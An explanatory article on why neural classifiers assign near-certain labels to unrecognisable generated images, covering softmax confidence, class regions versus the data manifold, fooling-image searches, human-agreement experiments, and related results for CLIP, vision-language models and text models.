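# Why a classifier's class regions differ from the true data manifold, and how generated inputs get confident labels that people reject

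## What do "class region" and "data manifold" mean?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train a network on many labelled pictures, changing the weights until it returns the right labels. The trained network will accept any grid of pixels, and most grids don't look like anything. A computer search over pixels can therefore find pictures that a classifier labels with near certainty but in which people see only noise or a different object. The usual explanation is that the set of inputs that get a label, called the class region, differs in size and shape from the set of real pictures of the thing, called the data manifold.

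A classifier might label colour images, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, as cat, dog or truck. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs common in this research, has this format and includes these three labels among its ten classes. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each scaled between 0 and 1. The image is therefore a point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions. If each number can take 256 values, as in an ordinary image file, the cube contains about 10^7,398 different images.

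### From scores to confidence

The network ends by computing one raw score per class, called a logit. A formula named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With s(cat), s(dog) and s(truck) for the scores,

p(cat | x) = exp(s(cat)) / [exp(s(cat)) + exp(s(dog)) + exp(s(truck))],

and likewise for the other classes. Suppose some photograph x scores 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for truck. The exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 156.8, so cat gets about 95%, dog about 5%, and truck the sliver that remains. "Confidence" means the largest of these probabilities.

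The division forces the three numbers to sum to one, which leaves nothing for "none of these". Given a picture of television static, the classifier still has to split 100% among cat, dog and truck. The closest it can come to abstaining is to give each a third, and nothing in the formula pushes unfamiliar inputs towards that even split.

Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 100 from all of them, to get −95, −98 and −100, leaves the probabilities unchanged. So a confidence of 95% means that the cat score exceeds the dog and truck scores by a certain margin. It does not measure how much the picture looks like a cat. Finding out whether the classifier is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 95% requires testing it on pictures whose correct labels are known.

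A network's typical confidence also depends on how it was trained. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report that standard networks often assign 95% confidence or more to CIFAR-10 test images, while robust classifiers (networks trained to keep their label under small worst-case changes to the image) assign only 60 to 70% to the images they classify correctly.

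### The class region

The classifier's answer f(x) is the class with the highest probability. The class region, or decision region, of "cat" is the set of all inputs x with f(x) = cat. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) calls this set the "argmax pre-image". Except for exact ties, the three class regions divide up the entire cube, including images of static, so at least one label must cover a third or more of those 10^7,398 images. This follows from having a fixed list of labels, however well the network is trained.

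The high-confidence region is the part of the class region where p(cat | x) exceeds a chosen threshold. Salvatore and colleagues set the threshold at 0.9 and call this region the network's "perceptual manifold" for that class. The region has some thickness around every image in it, although "manifold" suggests something thin. The network's output varies continuously with its input, so if p(cat | x) is above 0.9 at some image, it stays above 0.9 for a small enough change in any of the 3,072 directions. Researchers have to measure how thick the region is.

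### The data manifold

One can change the background colour in a photograph of a cat and still have a natural image, as *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) points out, but changing pixel values at random produces something that looks like noise. The pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image either, which *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) takes as a sign that the set of natural images is curved.

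A manifold is a smooth object, like a curve or a surface but of any dimension, inside a larger space. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines a manifold's intrinsic dimension, d, as the number of coordinates needed to describe it near any of its points. The ambient dimension is the dimension of the surrounding space, here 3,072. According to the manifold hypothesis, real data lie on or near a manifold whose d is far below the ambient dimension. The survey's clearest example is a set of 698 pictures of one sculpted face, each with 64 × 64 = 4,096 grey values. Only the camera's position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) are thought to vary, so the pictures should form a three-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space.

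At each point, a manifold has a tangent space, the flat d-dimensional space that best approximates it there, as a tabletop touches a ball. Small changes along the tangent space are realistic ones, such as the cat turning its head a little or the light getting warmer, and all other directions lead off the manifold. If the cat photographs had an intrinsic dimension of 20, each photograph would have 20 independent directions of realistic change and 3,052 directions leading off the manifold. A class region has volume in the cube, but a set with d below 3,072 has none, so an image drawn at random has no chance of landing exactly on it.

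For classification, each class would ideally have its own separate piece of the manifold. In *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022) argue that image data lie on disconnected pieces of different dimensions. They tested this with generators, which are models trained to turn a short random code into a realistic input. They prove that a generator that is continuous on a connected set of codes has connected outputs, so it cannot cover two separate pieces without also producing points in the gap between them. They then compared one generator for the whole dataset with a set of generators, one per class, using the same amount of compute. On CIFAR-10, the per-class generators scored 133.3 on a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, compared with 146.7 for the single generator and 154.7 for a control that split the data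 at random.

This is decent but indirect evidence. Thin bridges between the classes might well produce the same pattern as a clean gap. The random split did about as well as the split by class on photographs of house numbers, and the per-class generators did clearly worse on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Brown and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few pictures per class.

The term "data manifold" should probably not be taken very literally. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* says that most real data fail the strict definition of a manifold because they have branches and a dimension that varies from place to place. For example, three lines meeting in a Y are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) also warns that machine learning researchers use the word loosely.

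The hypothesis that data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold hardly constrains a finite dataset by itself. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (Liu, Li and Li, 2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits onto some smooth closed two-dimensional surface with arbitrarily little distortion of those distances, provided the surface may have as many handles as it needs. Saying that a set of photographs lies on such a manifold therefore rules out no pattern of distances among them. To make the hypothesis informative, one has to add limits, for instance on the manifold's volume and on how sharply it may bend.

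Nobody can inspect the manifold directly, so researchers estimate its dimension, d, from a sample of pictures. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) get 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, depending on one setting of their method, and they concede that no one can be sure the dataset resembles a sample from a manifold. Different methods can disagree badly. The estimates that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tabulate run from 3.5 to 25.7 for the sculpted face, where the answer should be 3, and from 7.9 to 84.7 for handwritten 1s. The highest figures come from a method that counts directions of variation, which can go wrong in a large ambient space because many tiny variations can add up. Even so, few directions from a real image lead to other real images, and a great many lead to noise. This claim is weaker than the manifold hypothesis but is enough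 for most purposes.

### What a discriminative model leaves out

The cat/dog/truck classifier is a discriminative model. It learns p(class | x), the probability of each class given the input, and nothing about which inputs are likely to occur. A generative model learns the joint probability p(x, class), and with it p(x), the probability of the input itself. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(cat | x) = p(x, cat) / p(x), where p(x) = p(x, cat) + p(x, dog) + p(x, truck).

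Suppose the three joint probabilities for a good photograph are in the ratio 95:4:1, and those for a patch of static are in the same ratio but all smaller by a factor of 10^1,000. Dividing by p(x) cancels that factor, so both inputs come out as "cat, 95%". The two inputs still differ by that factor in a generative model's p(x), which a discriminative model doesn't compute.

In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) built generative classifiers that can reject suspicious inputs. In a generative classifier, the score for "cat" is the logarithm of p(x, cat), the joint probability of the input x and that label. The classifier can reject any input whose log p(x) is too many standard deviations below the average for the training data. It can also reject an input whose joint probability with the predicted label is too low, which should catch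 a clear picture of a cat labelled "dog". However, the two fully generative classifiers they tried got fewer than half of the ordinary CIFAR-10 images right. They also acknowledge that the generative models of the time missed some outliers, so a model's p(x) is only an estimate of the distribution of real images.

### Gradient ascent on the input

Training keeps the images fixed and changes the weights. To find an input that gets a chosen label, one keeps the weights fixed and changes the image instead. Salvatore and colleagues use this procedure to draw samples from a high-confidence region. They start with an image made of 3,072 random numbers between 0 and 1. They compute the gradient of log p(cat | x) with respect to the input, which shows whether raising each number slightly would raise or lower the probability of "cat", and by how much. They then move the whole image a small step in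 the direction of the gradient and bring any number that has left the range from 0 to 1 back inside it. They repeat these steps until p(cat | x) exceeds 0.9.

For softmax, the gradient is the gradient of the cat score minus the average of all three score gradients, each weighted by its current probability. A step can therefore succeed by raising the cat score or by lowering the dog and truck scores, and either counts equally under the stopping rule. Neither the step nor the stopping rule uses p(x), so the search stays on the manifold only by luck. A search from a random start commonly produces a fooling image, which the classifier labels with high confidence but people do not recognise as that class.

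### Type I and Type II errors

To call such a result an error, one needs a standard of what an input truly shows. The literature calls this standard the oracle, and in practice it means human judgement. Write f for the classifier and o for the oracle, and start from an image x on which they agree, say a cat that f labels "cat". An altered image x′ can then go wrong in either of two ways:

- Type II: f(x′) ≠ f(x) while o(x′) = o(x). People still see a cat, and the classifier's label has changed.
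- Type I: f(x′) = f(x) while o(x′) ≠ o(x). People no longer see a cat, and the classifier's label has stayed the same.

In *Adversarial Attack Type I*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2018) took the names "Type I" and "Type II" from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive and a Type II error is a false negative. An adversarial perturbation is a Type II example made by a small change. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is a change of at most 8/255 to each number in the image, about 3% of its range. In *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) note that optimising an input under a fixed model, as above, is one way to make Type I examples.

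A toy example from Tang and colleagues shows how a classifier can make both Type I and Type II errors. Each input has three features. The oracle judges by features 1 and 2, but the classifier has reached 100% accuracy on its training data by using features 1 and 3. Changing feature 3 can flip the classifier's label without changing the true class, which is a Type II error. The classifier also ignores feature 2, so its label can stay the same when a change to that feature changes the true class, which is a Type I error. Fixing one type of error doesn't necessarily fix the other. For example, a classifier that labels everything "cat" is immune to Type II attacks on cats but makes a Type I error on every dog and truck.

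Whether x′ is Type I or Type II depends on the image it is compared with. Suppose x′ looks like a truck and the classifier labels it "cat". Compared with a cat photograph, it is Type I, since the label stayed the same although the content really changed. Compared with a correctly labelled truck photograph, it is Type II. Jacobsen and colleagues make the general point that, without a limit on the size of the change, the same input can be either type, depending on the reference point.

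Human judgment is an imperfect source of true labels, because people disagree with one another and their answers depend on the question and the options they are given. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed altered handwritten digits to a group of people and counted a digit as changed only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label. A different cut-off would have given different success rates, and an image that splits the group evenly has no clear true label. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that it is hard to replace people with a formula, such as a distance between images that is always smaller within a class than across classes. Constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because anyone who had it could label each new image by its nearest labelled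 neighbour.

Besides the ordinary classes, the oracle can return a "garbage class", written ⊥, for inputs that no one could label. The classifier has no such output, so any label it gives to one of these inputs is wrong, though its confidence in that label can be high or low.

If o can return ⊥, the inputs that f wrongly labels "cat" fall into two groups. Some resemble no real image, so o(x′) = ⊥, and these lie far off the manifold. Others are realistic pictures of something else, such as a truck, so o(x′) = truck, and these lie on or near the trucks' part of the manifold. The definition of Type I given above covers both groups, while the stricter one that Tramèr and colleagues use excludes ⊥ and covers only the second. An input can also be off the manifold and still recognisable, since people will agree on labels for many inputs that the data would never contain, such as a cat photograph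 with a faint layer of noise over it. An accurate estimate of p(x) would help detect static that f labels "cat", but not the truck, because a clear picture of a truck is a likely image.

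## How are unrecognisable images made that a classifier labels with near certainty?

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, introduced the term "fooling images" and made several thousand of them. They made most of them with an evolutionary algorithm, a trial-and-error search that needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights. They also used gradient ascent on the pixels, which needs both. Researchers still repeat these experiments and show the resulting images to people and to newer networks.

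### An evolutionary search over images

Nguyen and colleagues attacked two convolutional networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors all over an image. LeNet sorts handwritten digits into ten classes. It was trained on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 28 × 28 grey pixels, and it got 0.94% of the test digits wrong. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, which include starfish, bagels and remote controls. It was trained on 1.3 million photographs, and its top label was wrong for 42.6% of the test photographs, a respectable result at the time.

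The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, keeps an archive with one place per class. The place for "starfish" holds the image with the highest starfish probability found so far, its champion. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Pick an image from the archive at random and copy it.
2. Change the copy at random.
3. Run the classifier on the changed copy and read off the probability of every class.
4. Wherever the new image beats a class's champion, put it in the champion's place.

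The random change in step 2 does not use the classifier, so all the progress comes from which images step 4 keeps. Since step 1 can pick any champion, the best starfish image may descend from one that was once the champion for "bagel". Nguyen and colleagues report that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results but took more computation.

As in the gradient search, no step checks whether the image resembles a photograph.

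### Pixels or patterns

The simplest way to store an image for such a search is as a list of pixel values, which Nguyen and colleagues call a direct encoding. An MNIST-sized image takes 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, and the images for AlexNet took 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608. The numbers start out random. Each has a 10% chance of changing per mutation at first, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations. Because each number changes independently of its neighbours, the images look like television static.

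Evolution can also act on a small network that draws the image, rather than on a list of pixel values. This network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), takes a pixel's coordinates (x, y) and returns its colour, so running it once per pixel produces the whole image. Each unit applies a simple function, such as a sine wave or a bell curve. A bell curve applied to x makes the image symmetrical, because it has the same value at equal distances left and right of the centre, and a sine wave applied to y makes a pattern that repeats from top to bottom. Evolution changes the units, their connections and their weights. One such change can alter the entire image, while a mutation of the pixel list changes only scattered pixels.

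CPPNs can produce images that people recognise. On the website Picbreeder, visitors evolve CPPN images by choosing the ones they like, and they have bred pictures that they named after familiar objects. AlexNet's top label for these pictures often fits the name. So when Nguyen and colleagues used AlexNet instead of people to select images, they had some reason to expect recognisable pictures, and they write that they hoped for them.

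### What the searches found

For each of the ten digits, every run with the pixel encoding took at most 50 generations to produce static that LeNet labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Runs with CPPNs took only a few generations. The CPPN images had more strokes and regular shapes, but they did not look like digits either.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it was trained on a small dataset, so they tested AlexNet. They scored each image by averaging AlexNet's confidence over ten cropped and mirrored versions, which ruled out images that work only in one position. Pixel evolution did much worse than it had on LeNet. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. CPPN evolution reached a median of 88.11% in 5,000 generations, and many of its images scored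 99.99%.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran AlexNet on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. Its median confidence was 60.3% overall, 86.7% for the photographs it classified correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. The median for CPPN images, 88.11%, was slightly higher than the median for correctly classified photographs. Screening out fooling images by rejecting everything below 88% would therefore throw away more than half of AlexNet's correct answers and still let half of the CPPN images through.

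The gradient ascent runs started from the average ImageNet image plus a little random noise, and followed the gradient of the chosen class's probability until that probability reached 99.99%. These images were also mostly unrecognisable, and looked different from both the evolved static and the CPPN patterns. Shrinking the pixel values slightly at every step made parts of objects easier to see, and average confidence fell only to about 98.6%. Heavier blurring made some pictures clearer still, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

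The low score for pixel evolution on AlexNet could mean that high-confidence static is rare, or that the search stopped too early. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, settled this by repeating the experiments with larger budgets. They also added two newer classifiers: ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts the image into square patches and relates them to one another. The original settings amount to about 2,000 classifier queries per class for CPPNs and 8,000 for pixels, while the extended runs used 50,000 for both. Each figure in the table is the median confidence over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

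| Classifier | CPPN, 2,000 queries | CPPN, 50,000 | Pixels, 8,000 | Pixels, 50,000 | SPOOF, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

With the original settings, the AlexNet figures are close to those of Nguyen and colleagues. With the larger budget, the figure for pixel evolution on AlexNet rises from about 26% to nearly 100%. AlexNet therefore gives confident labels to many images of static, but the 2014 search did not run long enough to find them.

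The last column is for SPOOF, a method Gupta and colleagues introduced in a paper of the same name. It starts from a completely black image. At each step it picks one pixel and one of its three colour values at random, sets that value to a random number, and keeps the change only if the probability of the target class goes up. It uses no population, gradient or pattern-drawing network. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so 50,000 steps can't try most of them. The finished images are still almost entirely black, with 1.25% to 3.62% of their pixels changed.

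On AlexNet, SPOOF failed for about 11% of classes, and the mean confidence was 75%, well below the median. On ViT-B/16 it succeeded for all 1,000 classes, and median confidence passed 95% after about 13,700 queries. Gupta and colleagues call ViT-B/16 arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier, though its design dates from 2020. Their results show that a more accurate architecture is not necessarily harder to fool, since static and near-blank images fooled ViT-B/16 faster than they fooled the much older AlexNet.

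### Features of the class without the object

The CPPN images contain some features of the classes they are labelled as. The one for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white ground, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that evolution only has to produce features that set a class apart from the other 999, and can leave out the rest of the object. Red stitching on white may be enough for "baseball" if no other ImageNet class has it, and a ball's round outline adds little if many other classes are round.

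LeNet's images contain similar traces. CPPN images for "1" tend to have vertical bars, and those for "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. Nguyen and colleagues saw the same tendencies across 50 independent runs, so these patterns are unlikely to be random accidents of the search.

Many of the images repeat one element many times. CPPNs produce repetition naturally, so the repeats might have had no effect on AlexNet's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by removing some of the copies by hand and running AlexNet again. In many images the confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score, but the remaining copies were enough to produce most of it. Real remote controls do not have endless rows of buttons, so a classifier that relied on an object's overall arrangement should give a picture with such rows a lower score. Nguyen and colleagues take this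 as a sign that these networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the global structure of objects. The test was informal, and they do not report how many images they altered or the average drop in confidence, so it supports their interpretation but does not measure the size of the effect.

Within one run, the highest-scoring images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. Shared ancestry explains part of this, because an image that scores well for one lizard can enter the archive for another after a small change. But a small change would not be enough if AlexNet used unrelated features for the three lizards. In a different run, the lizard images again resembled one another but looked nothing like those from the first run. AlexNet must therefore accept quite different patterns for the same class.

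CPPN evolution failed to produce high-confidence images for most of ImageNet's many dog and cat classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations and do not choose between them. AlexNet was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of anything else, so it may be better at recognising them. Or the softmax may be responsible, since a picture that raises the score for Japanese spaniel probably raises it for Blenheim spaniel too, and the probability is then split between the two. In that case, the low confidence wouldn't mean that AlexNet had detected anything wrong with the picture.

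The static and the near-blank images from SPOOF show much less of any visible class features. The psychologists Zhou and Firestone noticed a small object-like patch near the centre of some of the static, but only when they looked very closely. So visible class features are typical of images drawn by CPPNs, but a classifier does not need them to be confident.

### Images that fool several networks

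Fooling images evolved on one network often get the same label from a second, which suggests that they exploit more than the accidents of one network's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights, then evolved CPPN images on one network of each pair and tested them on the other. For the ImageNet pair, the second network gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images on average, compared with about 0.1% expected if the two networks' labels were unrelated, since there are 1,000 classes. For the MNIST pair, the networks agreed on 46.0% of the images, compared with 10% expected for unrelated labels.

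Two networks that gave an image the same label were not always both confident in it. Both ImageNet networks gave at least 99% confidence to the same label for only 6.1% of the images, compared with 27.3% for the MNIST pair. When two networks agreed on a label, the one used to evolve the image was more confident in 96.6% of cases for ImageNet and 92.2% for MNIST. An evolved image therefore seems to contain both features that any network trained on those data detects and details tuned to one network's weights.

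Fewer images transferred between networks with different architectures, but some still did. AlexNet and the more accurate GoogLeNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet and 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

Nguyen and colleagues then evolved images against AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet at once, scoring each image by the average of the three networks' confidences. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image that averaged 90% or more, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% is a demanding target, because even if two networks are completely certain, the third must give at least 70%. However, two of the three networks were similar, since CaffeNet is a slight modification of AlexNet. Using the ensemble made fooling images harder to find but did not rule them out. Teaching AlexNet to recognise fooling images as a separate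 class made new ones much harder to evolve, but the same retraining had no lasting effect on LeNet.

### Do people see anything in them?

Nguyen and colleagues judged by eye that their images were unrecognisable and reported no test with human subjects. They noted that some of the pictures, such as the one for "chain-link fence", resemble their class once the viewer knows the label. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested human subjects in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They recruited about 200 people online for each experiment, told them that a machine had looked at some pictures and given surprising answers, and asked them to guess those answers.

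The first experiment used 48 of the CPPN images that had fooled AlexNet. Under each image, participants saw AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images. Zhou and Firestone wondered whether crude similarities could explain this, since anyone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob. To test this, they ran a second experiment that paired AlexNet's first choice with its second, such as "bagel" with "pretzel". Most people still tended to pick the first choice.

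In two harder versions, participants chose from all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer as before. The other was asked "What is this?" and picked a label, and did about equally well. For 63% of the images, AlexNet's label was among the five that the guessing group chose most often, compared with 10.4% by chance. Another experiment used eight of the static images. Participants saw all eight together with a label, such as "robin", and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that matched best. They chose each of the eight images for its own label more often than chance. Three further experiments found similar agreement on altered digits, altered photographs and textured 3D objects, which are adversarial perturbations and not fooling images.

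The headline figures, mostly around 90%, are the percentages of participants who did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that this exaggerates the agreement between people and the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, a person guessing blindly would get one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. By the binomial distribution, about 26% of people guessing blindly would get two or more matches and about 37% would get exactly one, so this method would count 26 + 37/2, or roughly 45%, of them as agreeing with the machine.

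Dujmović and colleagues used the original data to compute the average share of trials on which people agreed with AlexNet. The table lists these averages beside Zhou and Firestone's counts.

| Task | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% | 94% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% | 71% |
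| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Eight static images, match one to a label | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% | 100% |

Both ways of counting show that people agree with AlexNet more than chance would predict. With 48 labels to choose from, though, they disagreed with it nine times out of ten, and none of the 335 participants agreed with it on as many as half of the images. On average, AlexNet's label was the ninth or tenth most popular choice. Agreement varied widely between images. A few, such as the chain-link fence, look like their class, so by definition they aren't fooling images. Others share a colour or a shape with several classes. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was no better than chance.

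Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. For ten of the CPPN images, they chose wrong labels that shared an obvious feature with the picture. For example, AlexNet labels an image of a glowing orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with AlexNet's label 28.5% of the time, with chance at 25%. When the wrong labels were drawn at random, agreement on the same ten images was 49.8%. They also tested the fooling images that other people had rated most and least like each class, all of which the network labelled with the same confidence. Agreement was well above chance for the most similar images and below chance for the least similar ones.

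They also made new static with a gradient-based method, starting from random pixels and stopping when AlexNet or a newer network, ResNet-18, gave the target class more than 99% confidence. Participants saw photographs of the class and tried to pick the matching image out of three. They scored at chance overall, and no single image was identified significantly more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone had found some agreement on static, but their images came from an evolutionary algorithm. The scoring may explain the difference, though neither group tested this. Nguyen and colleagues averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten crops, and an image that has to keep a high score when cropped and mirrored may need coarser structure that people can see.

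In the last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues looked for images that nearly all networks label alike, because such images might contain features that people also use. After excluding images that did show the labelled object, they had 20 CPPN images that at least nine out of ten networks labelled the same way with high confidence. When the wrong labels to choose from were tempting, two randomly chosen networks agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time, below the chance level of 25%. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks. Transfer between networks is therefore poor evidence that an image contains anything people would use to recognise the object.

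Using the most tempting wrong labels as alternatives makes the test severe, because it can lower agreement even when a picture contains some real information about its class. Agreement rose to 49.8% with random labels, which suggests that these ten pictures did contain such information. The two groups disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data themselves. People can see that a picture has something in common with the classifier's label, but usually not enough to choose that label over others that fit about as well.

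When people pick a label from a list, the one that fits best may still fit badly. Like a softmax classifier, the participants could not answer "none of these". Zhou and Firestone note that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction the classifiers cannot express. They also doubt that people would have named the classes without seeing the labels. The oracle in the definition of a fooling image can return "none of these", so most of the 48 pictures probably still count as errors by AlexNet. A direct test would be to let people name the pictures freely or choose "none of these". Dujmović and colleagues asked 20 people to label the 20 transferable images in their own words, but used the answers only to choose tempting alternatives.

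The experiments show that people see some connection between the pictures and their labels, so the pictures are not "totally unrecognisable" in the strongest sense. But AlexNet was still much more confident than people were. It gave its label more than 99% confidence with 999 alternatives available, while people with 47 alternatives picked the same label about a tenth of the time.

### Models that connect images and text

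The classifiers described so far have a fixed list of labels, but CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, lets the user supply any captions. It turns the image and each caption into vectors (lists of numbers) and scores their match by the cosine of the angle between them. A perfect match would score 1, but even a good caption scores only about 0.3.

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, searched for one image that would match the titles of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. They started from random pixels and, at each of 1,000 steps, used the gradient to raise whichever of the ten scores was lowest. The resulting image looks like none of the paintings but scored 0.54 or 0.55 on every title. The actual paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles, so in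 an image search over this collection, the fooling image would come first for all ten.

Such a high score is also suspicious because real pictures do not reach it, so a search engine could flag anything above 0.4. An attacker could respond by stopping once the generated image scores just above the real painting.

Unlike these classifiers, chatbots that accept images answer in free text and can say that they don't know. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) includes two such models' answers to photographs with increasing blur or noise. Claude correctly placed a bridge in Kyoto with a stated confidence of 90%, and under heavy blur it answered "Lake" with 60%. GPT-4V, shown a picture of sheep under heavy noise, replied that it was hard to make anything out. Nobody had optimised these ordinary photographs to fool the models. A stated confidence is also generated text, which need not match any probability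 inside the model.

*GHOST* (2025) describes a method for generating optimised, natural-looking pictures that make such models report an object that isn't there. It succeeded more than 28% of the time, and pictures made against one model, Qwen2.5-VL, misled GPT-4o 66.5% of the time. Human judges confirmed that the object was absent. People can easily recognise what these pictures show, though, so the pictures are more like adversarial perturbations than static. Gupta and colleagues used static and near-blank images but tested only classifiers with fixed labels. These experiments don't show whether a current chatbot would confidently name an object in such an image or decline to answer.

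### Removing words from a text

Models that process text also give confident labels to meaningless inputs. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used input reduction, which repeatedly deletes the word whose removal is estimated to lower the model's confidence least, for as long as the model's answer stays the same. One model read a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to the word "did". Across three tasks, the reduced texts averaged about two words, while the models' confidence stayed close to its original level. When people were given the reduced texts, their score on questions about a passage fell from 81 to 32 out of 100, and their accuracy on questions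 about a picture fell from 76% to 41%. Asked whether a reduced text or one with words deleted at random fitted the original better, they split almost evenly. Since the model's answer stays the same after the question becomes meaningless, these are Type I errors in the broad sense that allows the oracle to return "none of these". They are a milder case than a nearly black image labelled "volcano", because the model still had the whole passage or picture and may have relied on what people usually ask about it.

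## Why is a classifier confident about inputs far from its training data?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is −log p(correct class | x). This is about 0.05 if the network gives the correct class 95% probability, and 4.6 if it gives it 1%. Training minimises the average over the training images, which don't include television static. Two networks that assign the same probabilities to every training image therefore have the same loss, even if one labels a patch of static "cat" with 99% confidence and the other splits it evenly between cat, dog and truck. A trained network's output on static depends on the kind of function it computes.

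Once a network labels every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the network more confident on those images. For example, doubling every score doubles the gaps between the correct class and the others, which lowers the loss. The loss does not prevent large gaps on inputs that aren't photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis about fooling images is that, in a high-dimensional space, a discriminative model may give a class a much larger region than its training examples occupy. An image in that region that is far from every boundary may then get high confidence, even if it is also far from any natural image of the class. This assumes that confidence keeps rising with distance from the boundary.

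They also suggest that a generative model might be harder to fool, because a fooling image should have a low p(x), but the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ran a related test on handwritten digits with a generative model, the MP-DBM. It misclassified 0.88% of the ordinary test digits but 97.5% of the adversarially perturbed ones. They conclude that being generative is not enough by itself. However, they used altered digits rather than static, and did not test whether a low p(x) would have identified the altered digits.

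### A correct posterior can be confident too

High confidence far from the data need not be a mistake in the calculation. Suppose each input is a single number x, and there are two equally common classes. Both follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with variance 1, one centred at −1 and the other at +1. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of the right-hand class. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is [(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²]/2 = 2x, so

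p(right | x) = 1 / [1 + exp(−2x)].

At x = 1, the centre of the right-hand class, this probability is 88%. At x = 10 it differs from 1 by only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Hardly any inputs fall near x = 10, where the density p(x) is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.23 at x = 1. A classifier that had learned the exact posterior would therefore be much more confident about an input that almost never occurs than about the most typical member of the class.

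The posterior p(class | x) is correct here because it gives the probability of each class assuming that x came from one of the two. An input at 10 is nine standard deviations from the right-hand centre and eleven from the left-hand one, so under that assumption the right-hand class is far more likely. The posterior does not measure whether x belongs to any known class at all.

The confident answer also depends on the exact shape of the tails. If the left-hand class had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the classifier would assign an input at 10 to that class, again with near certainty, even though the class's centre is farther away. In either case, a training set of ordinary size would contain no examples near 10, so it would provide no direct evidence of which answer was right.

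### Why ReLU networks become certain far away

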